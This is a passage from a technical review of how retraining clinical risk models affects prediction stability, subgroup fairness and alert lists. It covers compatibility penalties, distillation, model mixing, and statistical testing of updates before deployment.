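*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) examined lists that a care manager might use to decide whom to contact. Using records from Stanford's hospitals, the researchers predicted each month which patients would have an emergency admission in the next 30 days. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network ten times each on identical data. AUROC was about 0.91 for both and hardly varied between runs, but the patients on the lists changed. The network's lists varied more than the logistic regression's at every list length, and short lists varied more than long ones.

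The instability was worse for rare outcomes. For all emergency admissions, two runs of the network ranked about 3% of all patient pairs in opposite orders. Diabetes admissions were much rarer, following only 701 of about five million monthly predictions in the development data. For these, the figure was about 21% for the network and 5% for logistic regression.

The mix of patients on the list also depended on the seed. On a list of the 30 patients at highest risk, the shares of women and of white patients each varied by up to ten percentage points, or about three patients, between runs.

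Averaging the predictions of ten networks halved both differences and made the ranking more stable than logistic regression's, without changing AUROC. This takes ten times as much training and removes only the variation from the random seed, because all ten networks are trained on the same sample. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest referring cases to a clinician when the networks in such a group disagree.

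Training many versions of a model and picking the most compatible one achieves less compatibility than is possible. Ötles and colleagues trained 150 ordinary replacements for each old model by resampling or reshuffling the data and varying the penalty on the weights. They measured the share of patient pairs ordered correctly by the old model that the replacement also ordered correctly (C^R). This share varied among the 150, but even the highest value was well below what was possible.

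### Four ways to retrain a diabetes model

This instability may affect some groups of patients more than others. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, looked for such differences in data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression predicted whether a person would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on all past data, and retraining on a random sample of all past data as large as an average batch.

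The table gives ranges because the comparison was run separately for groups defined by sex, age, family income and caregiver's education. The arbitrariness score measures how much models trained on resampled data disagree about the same cases, so lower is better.

| Strategy | AUROC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
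| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

Training on the random sample gave a better AUROC than training on the latest batch, although the two were about the same size, so data from a longer period helped even without a larger sample. Stability improved most when the model was trained on all the data.

From one retraining to the next, between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped. The researchers classed a person as unstable if more than 20% of that person's predictions flipped between consecutive versions:

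| Characteristic | Less stable group | More stable group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older: 4.2% unstable | Younger: 1.3% |
| Sex | Female: 5.2% | Male: 4.2% |
| Family income | Lower: 5.4% | Higher: 3.6% |
| Caregiver's education | Lower: 5.1% | Higher: 4.4% |

Bilionis and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that instability disproportionately affects vulnerable groups. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 people, so in a group half that size, one percentage point is less than one person. Only the age difference is large relative to the flip rates. With an AUROC of about 0.6, the models are not far above guessing, so a prediction that never flips may be wrong every time. The flip rate also doesn't distinguish new errors from corrections.

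They also report that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages do not all support this. For example, the gap between boys and girls in the share of high-risk weeks that the model identified was smaller with the latest batch (13 percentage points) than with all past data (16 points).

Withholding uncertain predictions, which Lockfisch and colleagues suggest, can itself affect groups unequally. When Bilionis and colleagues withheld predictions for cases unlike any in the training data, 8.4% of people from lower-income families lost more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income families.

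Some subgroups are too small to assess even in large datasets. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared a random forest with a logistic regression for predicting death in intensive care, using two databases with more than 250,000 admissions. Each of 158 subgroups received a score that combined the AUROC difference between the two models with the subgroup's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score but were too few to support a firm conclusion. Of the nine subgroups with clear AUROC differences, only heart patients as a whole were numerous enough for one. In simulations, the method reported differences too often in small subgroups. One model was also less accurate overall, so some of the differences reflect its weaker performance rather than multiplicity.

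### Adding data that only some patients have

An update that adds a data source also divides patients into those who have the new data and those who don't. Siddappa and colleagues studied this in 78,475 visits to the emergency department of a US academic hospital. Their models made predictions three hours after arrival, when 83% of patients had at least one of 25 common laboratory results. Having results itself predicted admission, since 91.5% of the patients the hospital later admitted had them, compared with 76.8% of the others. The share of patients with results also varied by race, from 79% of Black patients to 85% of white patients.

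The researchers trained an old model on 15% of the patients and two replacements on another 55%, then tested all three on the remaining 30%. One replacement was a plain retrain with the same inputs as the old model. The other also used the new data and an indicator of whether the patient had any. Both replacements were trained on the same patients, so differences between them came from the added data. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random divisions of the patients.

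They ran three experiments. The last column gives the share of patient pairs ordered correctly by the original model that the replacement misordered, counting only pairs in which neither patient had the new data.

| Added data | Outcome | AUROC: plain retrain, then with added data | Newly misordered pairs: plain retrain, then with added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of chest X-ray reports | Intensive care or death | 0.888, 0.888 | 3.5%, 3.5% |
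| Laboratory results | Intensive care or death | 0.868, 0.885 | 6.0%, 7.2% |
| Laboratory results | Hospital admission | 0.767, 0.802 | 4.0%, 5.7% |

Adding X-ray text did not improve prediction and caused almost no extra misordering. Adding laboratory results improved prediction, but it also changed the ranking of patients who had no laboratory results, making it slightly worse. In the admission experiment, the AUROC for these patients was 0.733 after retraining without laboratory data and 0.729 after retraining with it.

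A short proof shows how this can happen in a linear model. The new model calculates a patient's log-odds as

log-odds = b + w·x + h × (u + v·z)

Here x is the patient's original inputs, w their weights and b a constant. The indicator h is 1 if the patient has laboratory results and 0 otherwise. The results are z, their weights are v, and u is a fixed amount added for anyone who has them. For two patients without results, h is 0 and the last term disappears. Subtracting one patient's log-odds from the other's also cancels b, which leaves

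difference = w·(x₁ − x₂)

The order of the two patients therefore depends only on w. If the old model was also linear, the update can change their order only by changing the weights on the original inputs.

Adding laboratory results to a model and retraining it can change the ranking of patients who have no results, because training estimates all the weights together. If the results provide some of the same information as age, the weight on age shrinks for every patient. In the admission experiment, it fell from 0.55 to 0.41 per standard deviation. Suppose one of two untested patients is a standard deviation older than average, and the other is of average age but has a fast heart rate that adds 0.48 to the log-odds in both models. The older patient ranks first when the weight on age is 0.55 and second when it is 0.41.

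Gradient-boosted trees, which build many decision trees in sequence, showed little of this extra misordering. A tree can handle patients with results separately from those without.

### Who dropped off the alert list

The effect on alerts was much larger. Each test set contained about 23,600 visits, including 889 in which a patient without laboratory results was admitted. A list of the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk included 167 of these patients (18.8%) after plain retraining, but only 38 (4.2%) when the model used laboratory data. The share of all admitted patients on the list rose from 35.9% to 38.4%. About three admitted patients with results gained an alert for each one without results who lost an alert.

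This happened even though the model with laboratory data was better calibrated for untested patients, as the earlier comparison of predicted and actual admission rates showed. It had correctly learned that they were less likely to be admitted, but it was poor at identifying those who would be. After plain retraining, an admitted patient without results had a 64% chance of ranking above a patient with results who went home. With laboratory data, the chance was 53%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random ranking.

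Admitted patients without laboratory results also lost alerts when Siddappa and colleagues used a fixed risk threshold instead of a fixed-length list, so the list's length was not the cause. The model with laboratory data flagged more visits than the plain retrain (23.2% versus 20.0%) but caught only 5.8% of these patients. With boosted trees, the share caught also fell, from 20.3% to 6.0%.

To find the cause, the researchers tested partial versions of the update in the admission experiment:

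| Model | AUROC | Newly misordered pairs without results | Admitted patients without results on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrain | 0.767 | 4.0% | 18.8% |
| Random numbers in place of results | 0.765 | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Indicator only | 0.773 | 4.1% | 9.6% |
| Results without the indicator | 0.793 | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| Results and indicator | 0.802 | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The extra misordering came from the laboratory values. Both the values and the indicator contributed to the lost alerts, and the indicator alone caused a larger loss than the values alone. When the outcome was intensive care or death, however, leaving out the indicator made no difference. A list of the top 5% included 30.7% of the untested patients with that outcome after plain retraining and 22.7% with laboratory values, whether or not the model also had the indicator. These figures are less certain because each test set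 had only about 24 such patients.

### Separate thresholds for patients with and without results

Several changes to the model recovered only part of the loss in the admission experiment. Adding a compatibility term to the training objective raised the share of admitted patients without results on the list from 4.2% to 11.3%. Hiding the results of a random 30% of tested patients during training raised it to 8.4%, and penalising departures from the plain retrain's weights raised it to 6.4%. Keeping the old model's score for every untested patient raised it the most, to 13.9%. These methods can preserve the order of untested patients, but they don't stop tested patients from moving ahead of them.

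The most effective remedy changed how patients were selected for the alert list, without changing the model. Siddappa and colleagues found that the plain retrain gave about 6% of alerts to patients without results, and they reserved that share for those patients. The remaining alerts went to the highest-risk patients with results, so each group in effect had its own threshold.

| Admitted patients on the top-20% list | Plain retrain | With laboratory data | With laboratory data and separate thresholds |
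|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| With results | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| Without results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Black patients without results | 14.2% | 3.9% | 11.7% |

Separate thresholds reduced overall performance only slightly because they moved few alerts. Judging from the percentages, about 240 of some 4,700 alerts moved to untested patients. A little over half of the moved alerts were for patients the hospital later admitted, compared with about 70% of the alerts they replaced. A hospital could reasonably accept this if early alerts are more useful for untested patients, but the study did not measure how useful the alerts were.

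Separate thresholds served Black patients less well. Black patients without laboratory results started with the lowest share on the list of any racial group and did not fully regain it. Their share ended 2.5 points below its level after plain retraining. In the 12 other groups checked, defined by race, age, sex or insurance, the share ended between 1.2 points below and 3.5 points above that level. Reserving places for untested patients as a whole does not control which of them get the places. Each test set included only about 63 admitted Black patients without results, but the shortfall was larger than random variation between data splits would explain.

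Copying the plain retrain's share of alerts also preserves any unfairness in how those alerts were distributed. After plain retraining, the list caught admitted patients without results at about the same rate as a random list of the same length. Doubling the share of alerts for patients without results raised that rate to 32.2%, and the list still caught 37.2% of all admitted patients, more than after plain retraining. Clinicians have to decide what share these patients should receive.

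### A second hospital and the limits of the evidence

The researchers wrote down four predictions before testing them on 100,000 emergency stays at a hospital in another US city, where 67% of patients had laboratory results after three hours. All four held. Among admitted patients without results, the share on the top-20% list fell from 22.6% after plain retraining to 4.9% with laboratory data. Separate thresholds restored it to 22.4%. Of the groups checked there, Black patients without results had the largest relative loss, from 14.9% to 1.6%. At the first hospital, patients covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, had the largest relative loss, from 6.3% to 0.7%. At the second hospital, separate thresholds brought every group to within two percentage points of its level after plain retraining.

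Such a close replication makes it unlikely that the loss of alerts was a quirk of one hospital's records, but its effect on patients is less clear. The updates were simulated on past data, so the study could count missed alerts but could not show that they harmed anyone. Both hospitals were US academic centres, and laboratory results were the only added data that improved prediction. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit a patient. In that case, the model learns the doctors' intentions as well as the patient's condition. This is less of a concern in the experiments on intensive care and death, where the losses were smaller but in the same direction.

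### Comparing every update with plain retraining

Comparing a new model only with the old one does not show whether retraining or added data caused the new errors. In the admission experiment, the update with laboratory data misordered 5.7% of the untested pairs that the old model had ordered correctly. Plain retraining misordered 4.0% of the same pairs, so the added data accounted for only 1.7 points. Every proposed update should therefore also be compared with a plain retrain, which uses the same recent patients but the old model's inputs. Training both several times, with different seeds and samples, shows whether the difference between them exceeds the variation between runs.

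The evaluator should report new errors, corrected errors and the share of patients with the outcome who are on the alert list. These figures are needed for each important patient group, and separately for patients with and without each added data source. Groups within the untested patients are also worth checking, because the figure for untested patients as a whole would not have shown the shortfall for Black patients at the first hospital. Choosing the groups in advance and giving the number of patients in each makes it harder to mistake chance differences for real ones. The report should say when a group is too small for a reliable estimate, because finding no evidence of harm in 20 patients is little reassurance.

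## Training a new model to keep what the old one got right

A developer can make an update more compatible by selecting among models trained in the usual way, or by changing how the new model is trained. Selection takes less work, because the only extra input it needs is the old model's predictions for a set of recent patients.

### Choosing among many retrained models

Models retrained on slightly different samples break different predictions, so a developer can train many of them and keep one that breaks few. Ötles and colleagues scored each candidate on patients held out of training:

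score = β × AUROC + (1 − β) × C^R

The weight β runs from 0 (only compatibility counts) to 1 (only AUROC counts). Suppose candidate A has an AUROC of 0.850 and a C^R of 0.940, and candidate B has 0.842 and 0.955. With β at 0.5, B scores higher, 0.8985 to 0.8950, but A scores higher once β exceeds about 0.65.

Setting β to 0.5 favours compatibility more than it seems to. A pair that the old model ordered correctly raises both AUROC and C^R if the candidate keeps it in order, whereas a pair that the candidate corrects raises only AUROC. If the old AUROC is 0.80, each kept pair counts 2.25 times as much as a corrected one, so a candidate must correct more than two old mistakes to offset each new one. Raising β to 0.8 lowers the ratio to 1.3. A hospital may find it easier to agree on this ratio than on β.

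A developer selecting among candidates can only choose from models that ordinary training produces, and the 150 standard candidates described earlier all fell well short of the highest possible C^R. Ötles and colleagues offer a counting argument for this. Of all the ways a new model could reach a given AUROC, most give a C^R close to that AUROC, and very few give one above 0.95. Real updates have a higher C^R than this argument suggests because the old and new models learn similar patterns, but a developer is still unlikely to reach very high compatibility by chance.

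### Choosing a whole sequence of models

A hospital that updates its model regularly can plan for several updates at once. Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, divide the data into batches by date and train a set of candidate models on the data up to each date. They discard any candidate whose error exceeds the best one's by more than a tolerance, such as 1%. From the rest, they pick one model per date to minimize the total change between consecutive models, which is a shortest-path problem. The developer deploys the last model and repeats the procedure when new data arrive.

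They tested this on 865,954 patient-days from a hospital system in Connecticut, predicting death or discharge to hospice care. The table compares the chosen sequences with those produced by picking the best-performing model each time.

| Model | Less change, 1% tolerance | AUROC lost | Less change, 10% tolerance | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47% | 0.5% | 70% | 0.9% |
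| Decision tree | 24% | 0.0% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Boosted trees | 23% | −0.1% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 34% | 1.4% | 84% | 15.0% |

The neural network's loss on new data exceeded the tolerance at both levels shown here, although Bertsimas and colleagues write that the loss was always well below it. The other three models became more stable with almost no loss. The researchers also simulated ten successive updates with boosted trees. Compared with ordinary selection, the model in use changed less in eight updates, by the same amount in one, and more in the first.

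"Change" here means change in the model's structure, measured, for example, by the squared differences between the weights of two logistic regressions. Models with similar structures often made similar predictions, but the study did not count new errors. The method also accepts measures of change based on predictions, so a hospital could use 1 − C^R instead.

### A penalty for new errors

The alternative to selection is to change the training objective. Training a risk model usually means minimising the log loss, L. For each patient, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient who dies after a predicted risk of 20% adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

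total loss = L + λD

In the main version, D equals L for patients the old model classified correctly and zero for everyone else. With λ at 1, the patient above adds 3.22 if the old model had flagged them and 1.61 if it had not. A larger λ increases the penalty on the new model for misclassifying patients the old one classified correctly.

The penalty amounts to giving some patients a weight of 1 + λ, so it works with any training software that accepts patient weights, including software for tree-based models. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) used regression trees this way.

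Bansal and colleagues tried three versions of D:

| Version | Which patients count | What the new model's risk should match |
|---|---|---|
| New-error | Those the old model got right | The outcome |
| Imitation | All | The old model's risk |
| Strict imitation | Those the old model got right | The old model's risk |

Plain imitation copies the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. If the old model predicted a 5% risk for a patient who died, the penalty for that patient is smallest when the new model also predicts 5%. Strict imitation leaves such patients out, but it can still copy a poor estimate. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the old model predicted 25% for a patient who died. The old classification was right, so the penalty pulls the new model's prediction towards 25%, even if the patient's true risk was 60%.

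The researchers compared the versions on predicting reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. They again trained the old logistic regression on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000. Without a penalty, C^BT was 0.72 for reoffending and 0.66 for loan default, compared with the 0.40 reported earlier for death in hospital. The new-error version gave the best trade-off between compatibility and AUROC on all three tasks. As λ rose, compatibility at first improved with little loss of AUROC, but further improvements lowered AUROC more.

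These starting scores probably exaggerate the problem, since hospitals rarely replace a model trained on 200 patients. A model that weak gets some patients right by luck, and a better model won't necessarily get the same ones right. The set-up also put imitation at a disadvantage, because the copied risks came from a poor model.

### When copying the old model works better

Imitation did much better when Yan and colleagues applied it to image classifiers. They call their method focal distillation. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, and the focal version concentrates on the cases that the old model got right:

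penalty = (a + b if the old model was right) × distance between the two models' outputs

Setting b to zero gives ordinary distillation, and setting a to zero gives a form of strict imitation. Yan and colleagues also tested the equivalent of Bansal and colleagues' new-error penalty, which gives more weight to images the old model got right. The old and new networks had the same design and training images. The table shows results for two standard image collections, with new errors as a share of all test images.

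| Training method | ImageNet: all errors | ImageNet: new errors | iNaturalist: all errors | iNaturalist: new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 41.1% | 7.8% |
| New-error penalty | 29.3% | 5.7% | 45.5% | 11.1% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 41.8% | 2.7% |
| Averaging many networks | 26.0% | 1.7% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

Focal distillation removed about two-thirds of the new errors but barely changed the total number of errors. The new-error penalty helped slightly on one collection and made things worse on the other. Yan and colleagues say it is hard to find a weight that is large enough to matter but doesn't lead the network to memorise the training images.

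These results probably conflict with Bansal and colleagues' because the old models differed in quality. Here the old network was as accurate as the new one, so its outputs were worth copying. A hospital whose old model is still well calibrated could reasonably try focal distillation. If the hospital is replacing the model because its risk estimates have become unreliable, the new-error penalty is safer, since it uses only the old model's classifications. Neither image experiment establishes which method is better for clinical models, because the outcomes they predict depend much more on chance.

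Averaging predictions worked best, but it required about 16 old networks and 16 new ones, so the developer would have needed to plan for it when building the old model. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a variant that averages the weights of several new networks into one, which takes no more computation to run than any single network. This reduced new errors as much as averaging the networks' predictions did.

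### A penalty for newly misordered pairs

The new-error penalty, like C^BT, depends on the old model's threshold. For hospitals that use rankings, Ötles and colleagues developed a training loss based on C^R.

They first had to solve a technical problem. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. C^R is a count of pairs, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the count gives no direction to follow. The researchers therefore replaced the count with a smooth S-shaped function, the sigmoid:

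σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × d))

Here d is the predicted risk of the patient who had the outcome minus that of the patient who did not, and s controls how steep the curve is. With s at 10, a pair in the right order by ten percentage points scores 0.73, and a pair in the wrong order by the same margin scores 0.27. To approximate C^R, they multiply each pair's score under the old model by its score under the new one, add up the products and divide by the sum of the old scores. The full training loss is:

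α × log loss + (1 − α) × (1 − approximate C^R)

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training. When α is 0, the loss depends only on the differences between patients' predicted risks. Adding five percentage points to every patient's predicted risk would leave the loss unchanged, so nothing in it keeps the predictions calibrated.

Even at α = 0, the new model does not become a copy of the old one. The loss keeps falling as pairs move further into the right order, and training still rewards correcting pairs that the old model narrowly misordered, though less than it rewards keeping pairs that were right. With s at 10, a pair that the old model misordered by five points has a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.62 for one it ordered correctly by five points.

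Ötles and colleagues tested the loss on 8,577 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They used the same prediction task as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of the paper that proposed the new-error penalty. In each of 40 repetitions, they divided the patients at random, trained an old logistic regression and then compared two ways of replacing it. One was to pick the best of 150 standard candidates using the weighted score. The other was to train with the new loss and pick from only three candidates, which gave the standard method the advantage. With α and β both at 0.5, the averages were:

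| | Standard training | Rank-based loss | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^R | 0.947 | 0.966 | 0.019 (0.005 to 0.035) |
| AUROC | 0.837 | 0.828 | −0.009 (−0.030 to 0.011) |

The share of previously correct pairs that the update misordered fell from 5.3% to 3.4%, a reduction of about a third.

### Why "no significant loss" does not mean no loss

Ötles and colleagues describe the AUROC of their updates as statistically non-inferior because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, which is a weak standard. The data are as consistent with a loss of 0.02 as with no loss, and the interval extends to a loss of 0.03. A loss of 0.03 would cancel more than half of the 0.05 gain in AUROC from the best standard update in the single repetition cited earlier.

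The standard is also easier to meet with a small study, because fewer patients give a wider interval, which is more likely to include zero. A proper non-inferiority test requires the developer to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the whole interval rules out any larger loss. If the largest acceptable loss were 0.01, this update would fail.

The researchers tried 121 combinations of α and β, and most raised average C^R but lowered average AUROC. In 57, the gain in C^R was statistically significant and the loss of AUROC was not. Most of these had α at 0.6 or below and β at 0.5 or below. Training mainly for compatibility and then selecting mainly on AUROC (α at 0.4 or below and β at 0.6 or above) worked badly and sometimes produced a significant loss. All 40 repetitions reused the same patients, so a developer should treat these values as a starting point and repeat the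 search on local data. The researchers evaluated updates only on AUROC and C^R, so calibration needs a separate check.

### Mixing the old model into the new one

A developer can also keep the old model and combine its predictions with those of a new one. Underwood, Reeve and colleagues (2026), in *Upgrading survival models with CARE*, do this for models that predict the time to an event:

combined score = θ × old score + (1 − θ) × new score

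Each score is the logarithm of the patient's relative risk. The method picks the θ between 0 and 1 that gives the best predictions for patients held out of training. It needs only the old model's predictions, so it works even when the original patient data are confidential or the old model is available only as an online calculator.

If both models order a pair of patients correctly, the combined score does too, because it adds two differences with the same sign. Its C^R can therefore never be lower than that of the new model alone. The combined score also correctly orders some of the pairs that only the old model got right. Suppose the old model orders such a pair correctly by a margin of 0.3 and the new model orders it incorrectly by 0.2. The combined score orders the pair correctly by 0.05 when θ is 0.5, but incorrectly when θ is 0.3. Mixing cannot correct a pair that both models get wrong,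 because both differences have the wrong sign.

Underwood and colleagues used the method to update SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, with data on about 284,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They added a measure of neighbourhood deprivation and two genetic risk scores. The C-statistic improved by 1.52% for women and 2.26% for men. Without the added predictors, the gains were about 0.5% and 0.4%.

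They chose θ for accuracy alone and did not count new errors. The best θ fell as the new dataset grew, so with plenty of data the old model has little influence and its correct predictions are less protected. A hospital that values compatibility could choose a larger θ and accept some loss of accuracy. It would also have to keep both models running.

Insurers use a related technique to update pricing models. They start training from the old model's predictions so that the new model learns only a correction, a strategy that *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) describes as popular. According to the paper, choosing a model's settings again at every update may make it less stable. Keeping them fixed is easy to try because it takes no extra work.

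### Compatibility for a particular user

The penalties described so far protect correct predictions for all patients, but each clinician sees only some of those patients. Martinez and colleagues give the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face and uses a system that detects skin cancer. An update that improves overall accuracy but makes new errors on faces would be bad for this doctor.

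One method extends the new-error penalty by separately weighting the user's own past cases and everyone's cases. The researchers tried eight combinations of weights and, for each user, picked the one with the best trade-off between AUROC and compatibility on held-out cases. The main test used ten students' records to predict whether each would answer a question correctly. The average improvement over the standard penalty was 22.7%, but this was raised by one student's improvement of more than 300%. The median was about 10%, and three of the ten students did worse. Users whose cases differed most from the rest tended to gain most.

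None of the tests used clinical data. In a hospital, if each doctor had a separate model, two doctors could also see different risks for the same patient. Fitting one version to each specialty or type of ward would avoid most of this confusion and give each version more data.

### Corrections given up and old mistakes kept

In the intensive care experiment, if the old model's AUROC was about 0.80, the rank-based loss avoided an average of around 15 new errors per 1,000 patient pairs but left around 24 old errors that would otherwise have been corrected. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well staff already compensate for the old model's mistakes. If they don't notice those mistakes, the hospital is worse off by about nine errors per 1,000 pairs.

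The new-error penalty can also preserve an old mistake, even though it never directly rewards one. Suppose a hospital flags patients with a risk above 20%, and the old model fails to flag a group whose true risk is 30%. Of 100 such patients, 30 die and 70 survive, so the old model counts as right about the 70 survivors. With λ at 1, each survivor counts twice in training. The new model therefore estimates the group's risk as 30/170, or 17.6%, and doesn't flag the group either. A model trained without the penalty would estimate 30% and flag them all.

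In general, the penalty lowers the predicted log-odds by up to ln(1 + λ) for patients the old model did not flag and raises them by up to the same amount for patients it did. A new intercept cannot undo this because it moves everyone's predicted risk in the same direction.

If the old model underestimated risk for uninsured patients or patients of one race, the penalty can carry that bias into the new model. The overall C^BT would look better as a result. A developer can guard against this by comparing predicted and observed risks in each group after training, and by setting λ to zero for any group where the old model was known to be biased.

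Adding a compatibility term to training does not guarantee that patients keep their places on an alert list. In the emergency department study described earlier, the term restored only about half of the places lost by admitted patients who had no laboratory results.

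## Testing a new model before it replaces the old one

Before a hospital switches to a new model, it should test the model on data from new patients and write down the passing criteria before anyone sees the results. Decisions are hardest for small groups of patients, because the data often can't show whether the new model is worse for them.

### The order of the test

1. Freeze the new model, including its threshold and the way it handles missing values. Write down which subgroups to check and the largest loss the hospital will accept in each.
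2. Collect recent patients whom the developer did not use to build, tune or choose the model, and wait for their outcomes.
3. Run the old and new models on these same patients.
4. Compare AUROC, calibration, net benefit, new errors, corrected errors and the number of alerts.
5. Repeat the comparison in each subgroup.
6. Ask clinicians to read the records of a sample of the new errors.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) set out a similar protocol in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In their version, a failed test ends the attempt and the old model stays in use. If the developer then repairs the new model, it must be tested on new patients, because adjusting a model until it passes amounts to training it on the test data.

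When a model is updated for use at one hospital, later patients from that hospital are the most relevant test group, although some statisticians regard such a test as weak evidence because only the date differs from the training data. Binuya and colleagues report a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each in some papers. If 5% of patients have the outcome, the test needs 2,000 patients to include 100 cases. That is enough to judge one model's overall performance, but comparing two models within a subgroup can take far more.

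A hospital that buys its model still needs local data to test it. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, a review of 1,382 cardiovascular models, found no published test on outside data for 58% of them. In the published tests, discrimination (the ability to separate patients with and without the outcome) fell by a median of 3.7% in patients who closely resembled those used to develop the model and by 17.2% in patients who differed a lot.

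The guidance that Binuya and colleagues reviewed recommends assessing calibration by reporting whether the average predicted risk matches the observed rate and whether the calibration slope is near 1, along with a plot of predicted against observed risk. It discourages the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a once-popular test of calibration, because it often misses poor calibration and its result is hard to interpret.

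Clinicians who read individual records can find causes that don't appear in the counts. A new error may be bad luck in a patient whose risk was close to the threshold, or it may come from a laboratory value in the wrong units. Reviewers will judge more fairly if they also see errors that the new model corrected and don't know which model made each prediction. If there are 40 new errors, they can read all the records. If there are thousands, they can read a random sample, but even if they find nothing dangerous in 30 records, up to about 10% of the new errors could still be dangerous.

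### Net benefit

Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Net benefit weights them according to the hospital's own threshold:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, a true positive is a flagged patient who has the outcome, a false positive is a flagged patient who does not, and t is the threshold. A hospital that flags patients at a 20% risk accepts four false positives for each true positive. Each false positive therefore offsets a quarter of a true positive, since 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. At a 10% threshold, it offsets one ninth.

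Suppose the 40 new errors and 70 corrections in the 1,000-patient example break down like this:

| | New errors | Corrections | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 15 newly missed | 10 newly caught | 5 fewer caught |
| Patients without the outcome | 25 new false alarms | 60 false alarms removed | 35 fewer false alarms |

Per 1,000 patients, the new model sends 40 fewer alerts and classifies 30 more patients correctly, with 35 fewer false alarms but five more missed cases. At a 20% threshold, net benefit rises by 35/4 − 5 = 3.75 per 1,000 patients, equivalent to catching 3.75 more cases with no extra false alarms. If a hospital with a 10% threshold saw the same counts, accuracy would rise by the same three percentage points, but net benefit would fall by 1.1 per 1,000 because the lower threshold gives more weight to the five additional missed cases.

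Net benefit also gives an absolute standard: a model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of flagging everybody and that of flagging nobody, which is zero. Many published models do not reliably meet this standard. The review of cardiovascular models tested some of them on clinical trial data at three thresholds: the outcome rate, half that rate and twice that rate. The models were beneficial or neutral at all three in only 22 of 132 evaluations (17%). Changing the intercept removed the harm at the outcome rate, but a substantial risk of harm remained at the other two thresholds unless the researchers also changed the slope. An evaluator should therefore calculate net benefit at every threshold the hospital uses, even after a simple recalibration.

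### Comparing two models on the same patients

The new model in the example is right about three percentage points more patients, but another 1,000 patients would give a slightly different figure. If b is the number of new errors, c the number of corrections and n the number of patients, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n

With 40 new errors and 70 corrections in 1,000 cases, the difference in accuracy is 3 percentage points and its standard error is √109.1 / 1,000, or 1.04 points. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.0 to 5.0 points.

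Testing each model on a different group of 1,000 patients would give a wider interval, from about 0 to 6 points. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would take more than twice as many patients in each group, because differences between the groups add noise. Pairing also makes comparisons of net benefit more precise. An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in net benefit with bootstrap samples, and *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* notes that drawing the same samples for both models gives narrower and more accurate intervals.

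The formula depends on the 110 patients whose classification flipped and hardly at all on the other 890. Balachandran (2026) builds on this in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. If both models classify a patient the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so that patient doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. Balachandran reports that old and new models agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases in realistic updates. Reviewing only the disagreements can save a lot of work when someone has to read each patient's notes to establish the outcome, as often happens with sepsis. The 110 flipped patients are enough to count new errors and corrections, but calibration and the compatibility scores need outcomes for other patients too.

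The whole interval lies above zero, so the new model is very likely more accurate. But it still makes the 40 new errors, a rate of 4.0% with an interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%. A hospital that wants to cap this rate has to set a separate limit.

### When a subgroup is too small to show harm

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a subgroup in which the new model makes 10 of its new errors and four of its corrections. Accuracy in this group falls by six percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The one-sided 95% bounds are −12.1 and +0.1 points, each 1.645 standard errors from the estimate.

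If a hospital blocks an update only when the data prove harm, the upper bound has to be below zero to block it. Here it is just above zero, so the update goes ahead. If the hospital instead requires the new model to pass a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of two points, the lower bound has to be above −2. It is −12.1, so the hospital keeps the old model.

The update passes the proven-harm rule only because the group is small. With 400 patients and the same error rates, the bounds would be about −9.0 and −3.0, and the update would fail both rules.

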